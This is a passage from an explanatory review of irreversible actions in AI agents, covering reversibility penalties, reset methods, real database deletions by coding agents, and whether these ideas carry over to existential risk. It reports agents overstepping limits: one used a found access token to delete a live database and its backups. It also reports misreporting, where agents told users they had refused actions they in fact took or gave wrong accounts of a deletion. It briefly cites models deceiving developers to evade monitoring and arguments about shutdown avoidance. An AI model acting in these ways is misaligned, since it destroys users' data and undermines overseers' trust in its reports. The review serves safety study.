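where both averages cover all the goals it might turn out to have. (It also discounts the future more heavily, by a factor of 1 − p per step.) Keeping options open is then part of doing the job well under uncertainty. But the formula values the *agent's* options, and Turner and colleagues warn that an agent sharing a world with people might prevent them from correcting it.

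Recent methods for software agents use both penalties and bans. *POLAR* (2026) scores the reversibility of each action on a scale, but rejects any action below a threshold. *Revisable by Design* treats irreversibility as a cost and argues that only better tools, not a better planner or language model, can reduce the cost of undoing an action already taken. Such tools could, for example, offer a way to compensate for mistakes.

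A large enough gain can outweigh a penalty on irreversibility, just as it can outweigh a fear penalty. The penalty also depends on which possible futures the planner considers. If the planner had not considered that the valley might be worth 18, the calculation would have favoured building. A penalty therefore suits losses that people would accept for a large enough gain, and a limit suits the rest.

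### Testing the measures against harm

Most of the experiments above cannot show which measure tracks harm, because the researchers who designed the penalties also decided what counted as a side effect. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli tried a more independent test, scoring agents on goals hidden from them. They let each agent act for ten steps, then calculated how well it could still pursue the hidden goal.

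In the crate world, AUP did better than an ordinary agent on 78% of 1,000 random goals. In a world where the agent could bump into a person, the figure was only 49%, and the researchers could not explain the difference. When the hidden goal was to finish the task without the side effect, AUP had a large advantage in both worlds. It also scored almost as well as the ordinary agent when the researchers reversed that goal, so it had kept both possibilities open. This is good evidence that AUP preserves options, but random goals are a poor substitute for human interests, since bumping into a person may barely affect most random goals.

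A better test would use cases on which the measures disagree, such as the garden, the vaccination and the broken arm. People affected by each outcome would rate its severity without knowing the penalties, and researchers would fix the baseline and the state description before seeing the ratings. If relative reachability penalized vaccinations as heavily as equally irreversible injuries, it would be measuring irreversibility instead of harm. If AUP did well only with extra goals chosen by people, that choice would explain most of its success. Researchers could then repeat the test with a more detailed description of the same events. If a measure's rankings changed, it would be responding to the description, since the harm would be the same.

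## Who can undo the damage: resets, rollbacks and agents in use

A robot at the bottom of the pit cannot climb out, but a person with a winch might lift it out in an hour. By the definition used so far, the fall is irreversible, because no policy the robot could follow leads back to the depot. The same fall is reversible if the designer draws the boundary of the modelled system to include the person.

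Sharma and colleagues give a simple way to write such a person into an MDP. At each step, the world behaves as usual with probability 1 − ε. With probability ε, someone steps in and puts the agent back in a starting state:

p̃ = (1 − ε)p + ερ

Here p is the ordinary probabilities of moving between states, and ρ is the distribution of starting states. A reset happens every 1/ε steps on average. Most experiments use resets every 100 to 1,000 steps, which corresponds to an ε between 0.01 and 0.001. Sharma and colleagues think people could reasonably arrange a reset every few hours or days, or once every 100,000 to 1,000,000 steps.

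Suppose someone visits the depot world once every 100,000 steps on average. The pit is then no longer absorbing, and a robot that falls in will eventually get back with probability 1, so the fall counts as fully reversible. The pit isn't a trap by Kosoy's definition either, because even a very long wait becomes negligible as γ approaches 1. But a robot with a short horizon gains almost nothing from the visits. At γ = 0.9, the pit's value is only 0.0009, compared with 10 for the depot.

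### Learning the way back

In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) tried to make the helper rarely needed by training the agent to reset itself. The agent learns a forward policy, which does the task, and a reset policy, which earns reward for restoring the starting conditions, such as a walking robot standing upright near where it began.

The reset policy also acts as a check on the forward policy. Before each action, the algorithm estimates how much reward the reset policy would earn if the agent took that action. If the reset reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, this is the estimated probability of getting back. When the estimate is below a threshold, the algorithm discards the action and switches to the reset policy. As the reset policy improves, more actions pass the check and the agent can explore further. The reset policy resembles Moldovan and Abbeel's return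 policy, but the agent learns it from experience and needs no model of the world.

Sometimes the agent gets stuck anyway and needs a reset from outside, which Eysenbach and colleagues call a hard reset. Showing that no policy could get the agent back is very difficult, so they treat a state as irreversible once the reset policy has failed N times in a row. Every truly irreversible state meets this condition, but so do some states that a more skilful agent could leave, especially early in training.

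In a simulated task where a robot arm can knock a puck out of its own reach, the method used half as many hard resets as ordinary training and eventually earned as much reward. With a simulated cheetah that could run off a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many and ended with a higher reward, since the ordinary agent spent much of its time stuck and waiting. In the puck task, an agent that requested a reset after one failed attempt used 64% fewer hard resets than ordinary training. Allowing four attempts raised the reduction to about 86%, though the reward fell by up to a quarter.

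The method treats harmless one-way steps as dangerous. In one small grid world, the agent could finish the task at either of two equally good goals, one of which it could never leave. The reset policy kept it away from that goal, just as it would keep the depot robot out of the garden. The method also counts all hard resets as equally bad, though Eysenbach and colleagues concede that breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach. A person can put the block back but can only replace the glass. Their simulations don't capture this difference, because one command restores everything.

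### Counting the helper's visits

To find out how much learning depends on resets, Sharma and colleagues built a benchmark of six simulated robot tasks with a reset only every 100,000 to 400,000 steps. They compared several methods designed for such conditions with a standard algorithm that got frequent resets. Three of the tasks have a simple success score between 0 and 1:

| Task | Standard algorithm, frequent resets | Best method, rare resets |
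|---|---|---|
| Put a mug in its place | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Close a door | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Insert a peg | 1.00 | 0.02 |

The peg result shows that resets both rescue an agent and keep returning it to places where it can practise. Without them, the agent drifts away or leaves the peg stuck beside the hole. Agents that did learn with rare resets were more robust. When the mug task began from random positions, the performance of two such agents fell by 2% and 14%, compared with 37% for the agent that had always started from the same few positions.

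In this benchmark, help arrives on a schedule. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) instead lets the agent decide when to call for it. The paper defines an irreversible state as one from which the agent cannot return to its starting states without outside help. Its standard example is an object that a robot arm has pushed off the table.

The PAINT agent trains a classifier to estimate whether a state is reversible, and it stops and requests a reset when the estimate falls below 0.5. The person who resets the environment also labels the states the agent has visited since the last request. Every state after an irreversible one is also irreversible, so the person only has to find the first irreversible state. With binary search, this takes about 17 labels for 100,000 steps. The agent then learns to avoid irreversible states because the algorithm values them as if they gave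 less than the worst possible reward forever.

PAINT needed 80 resets to learn the mug task and 124 to learn to insert a peg, or roughly one every 25,000 steps, and it asked for them less often as training went on. Leave No Trace needed significantly more resets. PAINT used about 1,000 labels in total for the mug and 2,100 for the peg, which Xie and colleagues acknowledge is still a lot for one simple skill. They also warn that the classifier may wrongly rate a new kind of irreversible state as reversible, and the agent could then stay stuck for a long time before calling for help.

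A PAINT agent asks for help when it estimates that it is already stuck, whereas the agents in Plaut and colleagues' theorems ask a mentor before they act. Asking afterwards is enough only if someone can still undo the damage, as when a mug has fallen to the floor but not broken.

### A rollback from outside

The rollback in *Learning to Undo* accounted for all of the 99.8% reduction in falls from the cliff. It compares the result of each step with the agent's prediction. If the result is much worse, the program sets the agent's next state to its current one, undoing the step.

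The agent seems not to have learned to stay away from the edge, but to have kept making the same mistakes while the program undid them. With rollback alone, the program undid 2.4 steps per episode, about as many as the ordinary agent's 2.2 falls. In the taxi game, the ordinary agent made 110.2 illegal pick-ups and drop-offs per episode, and the agent with rollback had 110.3 steps undone. The rewards are consistent with this explanation. The complete method averaged −180 on the cliff over 183 steps, each with a 1-point penalty, so the average cannot include the 100-point penalty for a fall.

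Sorstkins and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a way to restore the previous state, which can be hard to provide in a real system. This is a large assumption, because if a program can restore every earlier state, no action is irreversible and the agent has nothing to be careful about. The result is good evidence for building an undo wherever possible, but it provides little evidence about how an agent should behave without one.

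### Deleted databases

Damage is most often reversible on computers, since a copy of a file is as good as the original. AI agents now do much of their work there, with permission to run commands and delete things. Several have deleted data that their users then believed was permanently lost.

In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for running car-rental businesses. According to the founder's account in Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, a single command deleted both the database and the backups stored with it, and the outage lasted 30 hours.

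Abdelwahab gave the hosting company Railway's account of the deletion. The agent had found a long-lived access token on disk and used it to send a delete command directly to Railway's programming interface. A person who deleted the same storage volume on Railway's website would have had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but the programming interface deleted it immediately, "with no way to undo it". Railway still recovered the database, and PocketOS got all its data back.

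So the deletion was irreversible for the agent and for PocketOS, but not for Railway, which had its own snapshot. Earlier that month, in the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee had told another customer that the same command caused an "immediate, permanent deletion". That turned out to be true only of what customers could undo themselves.

Railway is also limited in what it can restore. Another customer, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, asked for the same recovery after a command inside the database had deleted its tables. Railway's staff replied that these were "two very different scenarios". The company has safeguards against the loss of a whole volume, but here the volume was intact and the command had deleted only its contents.

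The engineer Alexey Grigorev had a similar experience in February 2026, which he described in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure according to a file listing what exists. The file was on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began to build duplicates of it. Grigorev stopped it and asked the agent to remove the duplicates. He then copied the old file across, and the agent put it in place without his noticing. The agent then ran Terraform's destroy command, which deleted everything listed in the old file, including a database with two and a half years of students' coursework.

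The automatic backups were deleted along with the database. Grigorev paid for a more expensive support plan to get a quick reply, and while he waited he had to assume that the data might be gone permanently. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot that he could not see from his own account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone had 1,943,200 rows.

An agent may also be wrong about the damage it has done. Replit's AI coding tool wiped a database in July 2025. Fortune (2025) quoted the tool's user, Jason Lemkin, as saying that he should not have relied on its account of the deletion, and that he would have found the account was wrong if he had challenged it.

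The damage an agent does can't always be undone. In autumn 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* described an agent with access to a production server that wiped a finished season, leaving the show unable to air. If that report is right, nobody had a usable copy readily available.

### Do agents know what they cannot undo?

Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* that language models often answer correctly when asked whether a command that erases a whole disk is dangerous. But the same models are likely to miss the danger in the record of an actual task, or even to run such a command themselves when they act as agents. The researchers built a safeguard that makes use of this gap. One component rewrites the agent's situation as an abstract description, in which models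 spot risks more easily, and another judges the proposed action. Together they cut risky actions by 55.3%.

In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents know when to hold back. They wrote 263 pairs of tasks for simulated workplaces. The agent should go ahead with one task in each pair. The other task differs in one detail that makes going ahead wrong, such as a missing instruction or two records that contradict each other. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and the average was 45.7%.

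The models declined 63.0% of the time when the task would change something and 62.0% of the time when it only asked for a report, which suggests that they took little account of consequences. Seven models, told to cancel a flight and book another, cancelled the flight before they noticed that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three tried to transfer $5 million, and only the low balance of the simulated account stopped them. In 2.6% of the runs where an agent should have held back, it acted and then told the user that it had refused.

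The study does not quite measure whether models recognise irreversibility, because it puts all changes in one category, including both sending money and creating a file, which is easy to delete. It also covers only models from May 2026 or earlier. Newer ones may do better, although between generations of the GPT-5 and DeepSeek models, success at acting improved while success at holding back got worse.

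*Seen Is Set in Stone* isolates irreversibility more cleanly. In its 60 test worlds, an agent can read records and then travel back in time once to change something, but it can't change any fact it has already read about. Four of the five models tested read a record they should have left alone in a quarter to three quarters of episodes. For three of these four models, adding a one-sentence reminder to the rules removed a third to a half of these mistakes. Repeating the reminder at every record removed most of them for those three. The fourth, GPT-4o-mini, did not improve with any reminder. The other three could evidently work out what they would lose by reading a record, but did so reliably only when prompted at that moment.

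### Building the undo in advance

The system can include a prompt that makes the agent check a change before making it. Oh, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, argue that a wrong action often passes every check meant to confirm that it is right. Their procedure has the agent predict what each change will do, list specific ways it could be wrong, and test them with actions that change nothing. The agent makes the change only after ruling out all of them. For example, before running the destroy command, Grigorev's agent could have read the list to check whether it covered more than the duplicates.

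Asking a person to confirm an action may not prevent damage if that person shares the agent's mistaken belief. Grigorev's agent announced that it would use the destroy command, saying this would be cleaner and simpler. He found that logical and let it continue, because he too believed that only the duplicates were at stake. He has since stopped letting agents execute Terraform commands. He now reviews every plan and runs every destructive command himself, which helps only if he checks the plans more carefully than he checked that announcement.

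Delaying a deletion is more forgiving, because nobody has to spot the mistake beforehand. Railway (2026) now keeps volumes for 48 hours after a customer deletes them through its API, as it already did for deletions on its website, so a customer who notices the mistake in that time can undo it. When a customer restores a backup, Railway lets them inspect the change before it takes effect and keeps the previous volume. However, restoring a backup permanently removes any newer backups.

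The most important choice is where to keep the backups. PocketOS and Grigorev both had backups, but in each case one command deleted them along with the data. Both companies' data survived in a copy that neither the agent nor its user could reach. Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform does not manage. Every night, a program builds a new database from the latest backup and checks that the database is readable, because an untested backup may fail when needed. He has also turned on deletion protection, though an agent with enough permissions could turn it off.

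A deletion can still do harm even if the data is restored. PocketOS's customers had to run their businesses through a 30-hour outage, and restoring the database did not make up for the time they lost. A backup also cannot retrieve a payment or a leaked password, because the provider has no control over whoever received it.

### What incident reports cannot show

These cases show that agents do delete important data and that outsiders can sometimes recover it, but not how often either happens. Two public deletions might come from ten thousand tasks in which an agent could have deleted a live database, or from a hundred million. Nobody has published that total, or a matching figure for people, who also delete databases by accident.

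The published cases are also a biased sample. Dramatic losses attract readers, but a company that restores a file from last night's backup has little reason to write about it, and one that lost everything may prefer to keep quiet. The share of public cases that ended in recovery is therefore a poor guide to how likely recovery is in future cases.

The OECD keeps a public database of AI incidents with AI-written summaries, which can get basic facts wrong. Its entry on Grigorev, *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), states that he lost the data, although Amazon had restored it eight days before the entry's date. Fortune (2026) reported the recovery. The OECD's entry on PocketOS, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), also records "significant data loss". Anyone who counted permanent losses from these summaries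 would include two that were temporary.

Laboratory tests have a known total, but it is the wrong one for estimating real-world rates. Half of Liu and colleagues' tasks contain a reason to hold back, which is surely not true of half the tasks in an ordinary office. Cloud providers are better placed to estimate these rates because they can see how many deletions their customers make and how many they ask to reverse. But providers may struggle to tell which deletions an AI agent made. The agent at PocketOS, for example, used a valid token and sent the same kind of request as an ordinary deployment script.

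## Does the formal notion carry over to humanity?

PocketOS got its data back because another company had kept a copy. No outsider could restore humanity after an extinction, which is the main reason to think that results about agents without resets might apply to the human species. But those results describe a single program with a known reward. Whether they carry over depends on what people who study risks to humanity mean by a catastrophe, and on how much of the mathematics still holds when the agent is eight billion people.

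### Extinction, collapse and dystopia

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002 for outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential" (quoted in LessWrong's *existential risk*). In 2013 he added that the extinction must be premature and that the potential is for desirable development. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) shortened the definition to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. It divided such outcomes into extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation continues in a terrible form that nobody can change.

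Extinction resembles the pit, a single absorbing state. A dystopia spans many states, because people in it still move house, change jobs and have children, but nothing they do gets them out. A definition from *Time-weighted contrastive reward learning*, or *TW-CRL* (2025), a method for learning rewards from demonstrations, fits a dystopia better. It defines a trap state as any state, other than a goal, from which every action leads to another trap state, so the agent can move among trap states forever without reaching a goal. To apply this definition to humanity, someone would have to say which futures are the goals.

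Greaves's definition of catastrophe counts only early extinction, since humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does. Replacement by a successor species, or even by machines, need not be a catastrophe if the successors are as intelligent and as capable of well-being as people are. To cover cases other than extinction, she considers counting any event that destroys a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. The fraction could be 50% or 90% of the value that would be lost if everyone died painlessly today. Of the four tests in the depot world, the permanent loss of value is the closest to this.

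Nobody could be certain at the time that such a loss was permanent, since a dictatorship that looks unshakeable might still fall. Greaves therefore also considers definitions based on *expected* value. In one of her cases, a secret lock-in, a dictatorship uses powerful AI to make itself permanent and tells nobody outside its inner core, so the population rationally goes on hoping for a successful revolt. Greaves would prefer a definition by which the catastrophe happens at the takeover, and a later discovery of the truth is only evidence of it. Similarly, a car that can no longer stop before hitting a wall is already bound to crash, even if the driver hasn't seen the wall.

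### Fifty deaths or a billion dollars

Legislators use "catastrophic" for much smaller events. California's SB 53, whose enacted text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), regulates developers of AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will, in a single incident, materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

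This definition does not require the harm to be permanent. A cyberattack that destroys $1.1 billion of equipment qualifies even if the owners replace it all within a year. The law requires California's Department of Technology to review several definitions annually, starting by January 2027, but "catastrophic risk" is not among them. Illinois lawmakers passed a similar bill in June 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the bill's definition virtually identical to California's and New York's.

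Human extinction would exceed these thresholds, but some existential catastrophes might not. If a takeover were permanent but bloodless, only the injuries or property losses it caused would count toward the thresholds. A loss of control spread over decades might never involve a "single incident".

According to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign the EU code must report within two days if a model has caused a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. But that infrastructure is something like a power grid, which people outside the affected area could help to rebuild.

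A low threshold makes sense in a law meant to gather evidence, because reports limited to permanent losses to humanity would come too late to be useful. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes a dilemma for policymakers, who may entrench bad rules if they act early and leave society exposed if they wait. SB 53 tries to ease this dilemma by making companies disclose how they assess risks and report serious incidents.

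### Why some researchers expect it to carry over

Several researchers who study irreversible mistakes say they have large-scale risks in mind. Cohen and colleagues proved their theorem about curious agents for all computable environments because "we want to understand advanced agents in the real world". They explain that if the result had held only for small, fully visible MDPs, one could expect the problem to go away as AI improved, as self-driving car crashes may. They conclude that the difficulty of exploring safely is fundamental.

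Plaut and colleagues define catastrophe as "any kind of irreparable harm". They apply the word to bioterrorism, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and loss of control over AI, as well as to serious medical errors, crashed vehicles and discriminatory sentencing. They accept that developers can make recovery possible by training an agent in a laboratory, but argue that a sufficiently general agent will inevitably meet new situations once it leaves. Their theorems use one definition for all these cases, so the same formula applies to a surgical robot's chance of avoiding catastrophe and to a society's chance.

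Saunders makes a more modest claim in *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020). He said that the path to superintelligent AI would ideally not depend on a person watching and stepping in. But he expected that the principle behind such intervention might last, because it is often "easier to check whether an action is safe" than to specify the best one. As a practical use, he gave the example of a person who stops a chatbot from sending offensive replies.

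The strongest reason to expect the formal notion to carry over is that the two problems have the same structure. Humanity has one history, nobody can reset it, and later success cannot make up for a permanent loss. Bostrom made this argument without theorems in 2002, writing that people cannot deal with existential risks by trial and error because they would have no chance to learn from an error.

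The way risk compounds over time also carries over to humanity. Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. If every century were that dangerous, humanity's chance of surviving ten would be (5/6)¹⁰, or about 16%. A long future therefore requires the risk per century to keep falling.

### The agent's losses and humanity's

Moldovan and Abbeel's rover is safe if the *rover* can get home, and a trap worsens the best future the *agent* can achieve. An AI system could pass either test even if everyone had died, as long as it kept receiving its rewards. It could also fail both without any harm to people, for example when its owner retires it.

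Cohen and colleagues' theorem is easier to adapt because it applies to every event, not only the agent's destruction. If the event is human extinction, an agent that does well in every computable world keeps trying plans that could cause extinction until it happens or the agent can no longer cause it. The second possibility is the outcome everyone would want, although it meant incapacity when the event was the agent's own destruction. The adapted theorem is therefore a good argument for limiting what such an agent can do.

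The theorem defines an event as a set of possible histories of the agent's actions, observations and rewards, so it covers extinction only if extinction would leave some trace in what the agent observes. An agent that trades shares using a data feed might cause great harm without receiving any sign of it.

A reward function for humanity would also need a value for the time after extinction. In the depot world, the designer simply set the pit's reward to 0, but choosing the value for extinction is a moral question. Greaves notes that some views of population ethics do not clearly imply that early extinction is very bad, and that views which give great priority to reducing suffering may not imply it at all. If a designer who held such a view gave an average year of human history a reward of −1, a permanent 0 would be an improvement and extinction would not count as a trap. Applying the definition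 to humanity therefore requires first deciding which outcomes are valuable.

### Examples that nobody survives

The fear model, the sepsis study and the Pong Blocker all involved learning from recorded examples. Human extinction has no recorded examples, and would have none however dangerous the past had been, because people can only look back on a history in which they survived. Their survival so far is therefore weak evidence that the risks were small.

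Cohen and colleagues suggest one way to define destruction without an example: a person looks at a record of everything the agent did and observed, and says whether the agent seems to have been destroyed. This would work for humanity as well, because the person can judge a hypothetical record without living through the catastrophe. But this method only defines the catastrophe. To avoid one, an agent must also know which of its present actions lead to such a record, which requires a model or some experience.

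People have good models of some dangers. Astronomers can calculate the path of an asteroid that has never hit anything, and work backwards from the predicted impact to the last date on which a given spacecraft could deflect it. An engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI involves human choices and new technology, which nobody can model nearly as reliably.

Near misses provide some information. Greaves quotes President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of all-out nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis was "somewhere between one out of three and even". Researchers can study how the crisis developed, but they cannot rerun it repeatedly to check his figure.

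Smaller incidents are more common. Under SB 53, developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. Singer and colleagues write that models have already exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Developers can learn from such reports, much as Lipton and colleagues did from the steps before a crash. But developers can't tell from them whether the worst outcomes begin with the same warning signs as the small ones, and a secret lock-in would begin with no warning signs at all.

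### A mentor for an unfamiliar situation

The guarantees for agents that ask for help compare the agent with its mentor. Cohen and colleagues want the mentor to be a pilot for flying and a surgeon for surgery. Pilots and surgeons became competent through experience with situations similar to the ones they will face next. Nobody has that kind of experience with a civilisation that is building machines more capable than itself.

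People might still be cautious enough without it. A mentor who avoids what they don't understand will stay out of many dangers, but only while familiar actions remain safe. A government that has to respond to a new pathogen or a rival's new weapon has no familiar course to follow.

Plaut and colleagues suggest avoiding applications that have no safe mentor. A hospital can easily do this by not using the robot. For humanity to do it, every company and government able to build the system would have to refrain from building it.

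The mentor is also part of the world that the agent acts on. Saunders said that his method could still work then, as long as the supervisor could block any action that harmed or manipulated the supervisor or the communication channel between supervisor and agent. This condition is hard to meet for an AI system that talks to its overseers all day and is better than they are at predicting what will persuade them.

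### Many actors and no single policy

The formal test for irreversibility, whether *any policy* leads back, assumes that a single agent will carry out the policy. Suppose three countries have built weapons that all three would like to be rid of, but the first to disarm would be vulnerable to the others. The build-up is reversible by the formal definition, because a joint policy of disarming on the same day would undo it, but it may last forever if none of the countries trusts the others.

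Checking each actor separately can also miss a danger that they create together. Suppose 50 developers work independently and each accepts a 1% lifetime risk of causing an irreversible disaster. The chance that at least one of them causes it is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. To keep the combined risk at 1%, each would have to stay below about 0.02%, and a single developer who ignored that limit could use up the whole 1%.

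Game theory has models with several players, so the problem can be treated mathematically. But a designer who uses these models has to assume what people will do, rather than ask what they could do. The results then depend on that assumption, and political scientists disagree about it far more than engineers disagree about how a car's brakes will perform.

### How finely to describe the world

Nobody can write down the full state of the world, so any model of it leaves things out. A model that records only population and income would rate a dictatorship as highly as a democracy with the same population and income, so it would not show that people had lost the ability to change their government.

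Adding detail to the model also causes problems, as it did with measures of side effects. Suppose a model divides free societies into 99 states and puts every dystopia into one. A society that enters dystopia loses access to 99 of the 100 states, and relative reachability, with γ = 1, gives a penalty of 0.99. If a designer then models the same dystopia in more detail, dividing it into 9,900 states, entering it removes access to 99 of 9,999 states, and the penalty falls to about 0.01 even though the dystopia hasn't changed.

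*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects to an argument by Turner and colleagues that most agents would tend to avoid shutdown, which their model represents as a single absorbing state. The paper replaces that state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move around in but never leave. Similar reasoning then suggests that most agents would tend to enter Dreamland and stay. If agents would treat the two versions much alike, we can't predict how likely they are to accept shutdown from the shape of the state diagram. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) suggests that a clearer account of shutdown may weaken some traditional arguments for existential risk.

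Measures based on value depend less on how states are divided, because splitting a dystopia into more states does not change its value as long as each part has the same reward. They still require a description detailed enough to show what was lost. Greaves faces the same difficulty with a definition based on objective chances. The chance of recovery could be 0 or 1 in a complete physical description of the world but somewhere in between in the terms historians use, and it is hard to say which level of description is right.

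### Discounting a permanent loss

Discounting, the usual way of adding up rewards, can make a permanent loss count for almost nothing. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the future rewards of the robot at the depot have a present value of 10. If the robot is certain to fall into the pit 50 steps from now, it will lose every reward after that, but the present value drops by only 10 × 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.05.

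Cohen and colleagues measure how far ahead an agent looks by its effective horizon, the number of steps after which the remaining rewards carry at most a chosen small share of the total weight. With a share of 1% and γ = 0.9, the horizon is 44 steps, so the fall at step 50 lies beyond it. A larger γ lengthens the horizon but does not remove it. The table gives the fraction of present value lost if a steady income stops forever after a given number of years.

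| Discount factor per year | Stops after 50 years | After 500 years | After 5,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 61% | 0.7% | practically 0 |
| 0.999 | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |

The last row is close to the 0.1% a year at which the economist Nicholas Stern discounted the welfare of future people in his 2006 review of climate change. He did so only to allow for the chance that they would never exist. That is a better reason than impatience, but it does not suit decisions about extinction itself, because a policy that makes extinction less likely should also lower the discount rate. An analyst who keeps the rate fixed leaves out part of the policy's benefit.

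One alternative is a discount schedule whose horizon grows. If the reward at step t has a weight of 1/t², the horizon beyond which only 1% of the remaining weight lies is always about 99 times the agent's current age, so an agent at step 100 looks nearly 10,000 steps ahead. Cohen and colleagues' definitions allow such schedules, but their guarantee for Mentee, the agent that leaves exploration to a mentor, doesn't cover them because it requires a bounded horizon.

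The other option is to let γ approach 1, as Kosoy does. Permanent losses then keep their full weight, but a war that killed half of humanity would count as no loss if the survivors' descendants fully recovered. No sensible government would plan on that basis. Of the two options, this one seems better for deciding whether a catastrophe is *existential*, as long as nobody uses it to decide whether a catastrophe matters.

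### A collapse that might be reversible

Whether a collapse of civilisation is an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense depends entirely on whether people would recover. Greaves gives the example of a nuclear war or pandemic that leaves a small population living at subsistence level, where advanced technology never re-emerges. If technology re-emerged after a thousand years, the same war would not be an existential catastrophe, although it would exceed California's threshold millions of times over.

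The historical evidence is fairly encouraging. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of Europe's population in a few years, and European civilisation survived. Ord points out that isolated peoples have independently established civilisation at least seven times. He also thinks survivors would find rebuilding easier than their ancestors found it to start from nothing, because they would have domesticated plants and animals, iron they could reforge from old railings, and coal in abandoned mines that is easier to reach than it was in the eighteenth century.

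However, those seven cases concern farming and cities. People have industrialised from scratch only once, which is little evidence of how often the attempt would fail. William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), is also fairly optimistic about recovery, but worries that people may burn so much of the easily accessible coal that a later society would struggle to industrialise again. All seven civilisations also arose in the unusually stable climate since the last ice age, which a severe enough catastrophe might disturb. No collapse in the historical record was worldwide, so there were nearly always neighbours with food, skills and written records.

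A small population could die out while it is still recovering. If its chance of dying out were one in 10,000 each year, it would have about a 10% chance of dying out within a thousand years. The chance of recovery is therefore lower than an estimate that assumes nothing else goes wrong.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that a loss would be irreversible. They need to explain why realistic routes to restoration would stay closed. The paper separates two questions by writing

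existential risk through catastrophe = p × I

where p is the probability of a catastrophe and I is the probability that a catastrophe, if it happens, ends in a permanent loss. Suppose that p is 10% and I is 10%, for a risk of 1%. Better public health then prevents most of the milder catastrophes, which reduces p to 4%. The catastrophes that remain are worse on average, so I rises to 20%. Anyone who looked only at I would think that humanity had become more fragile, but the risk has fallen to 0.8%.

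No experiment can settle the value of I for a global collapse. The seven civilisations make it hard to believe that I is close to 1 for a disaster that leaves many survivors in several regions, but they don't show that it is below 1%. The difference between 1% and 20% matters a great deal to anyone deciding how much to spend on food stores or on preserving technical knowledge.

### Loss without a fatal step

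The same paper adds a second term for existential outcomes reached without a catastrophe. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), contrasts the usual picture of a decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, with an accumulative one. In the accumulative picture, many smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, insecurity and the erosion of trust, gradually weaken a society until an event it could once have withstood causes an irreversible collapse.

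Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), argue that humanity could lose control even without a sudden jump in AI abilities or AI systems that conspire against people. Economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because they depend on human workers, consumers, voters and soldiers. As AI takes over those roles, that dependence weakens, and so does people's power to correct what goes wrong. Each replacement may look like an ordinary improvement to whoever makes it.

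A point of no return seems able to represent this kind of loss even though nobody can identify a fatal step. A small invented model illustrates this. Let x be people's influence over their institutions, starting at 100. Each year, competition takes away 1 unit. People can win influence back, but only by using the influence they still have, so the most they can regain in a year is x/20.

At x = 60, people who tried their hardest would regain 3 units and lose 1. At x = 20, they would regain 1 and lose 1, so they could never get back to 100. Below 20, they would lose more than they regained however hard they tried. The model therefore has a sharp point of no return at 20. With 100 as the goal, the states at or below 20 form a trap set as *TW-CRL* defines one.

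If people make no effort, they reach that point after 80 years, and year 80 looks exactly like year 79. Even at x = 19, people who did all they could would keep some influence for about 60 more years. They might see their slow decline as a series of setbacks and go on expecting to reverse it, like the population in the secret lock-in.

The model also reproduces Kasirzadeh's trigger. A shock that removes 6 units at x = 60 leaves people at 54, from which they can recover. The same shock at x = 25 leaves them at 19, from which they cannot. An investigator would probably name the shock as the cause, although it was fatal because 75 units had already been lost.

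A point-of-no-return set can represent gradual loss, but only if the model tracks what is accumulating. The model also makes assumptions that are much harder to justify for a society than for a car. There is no agreed unit for human influence, and the position of the boundary depends on the rate of recovery, which is the least certain number in the model. If people can coordinate only half of the possible effort, they regain at most x/40 a year, and the point of no return moves from 20 to 40. Whether a society at 30 could still recover would then depend on how well its members cooperate.

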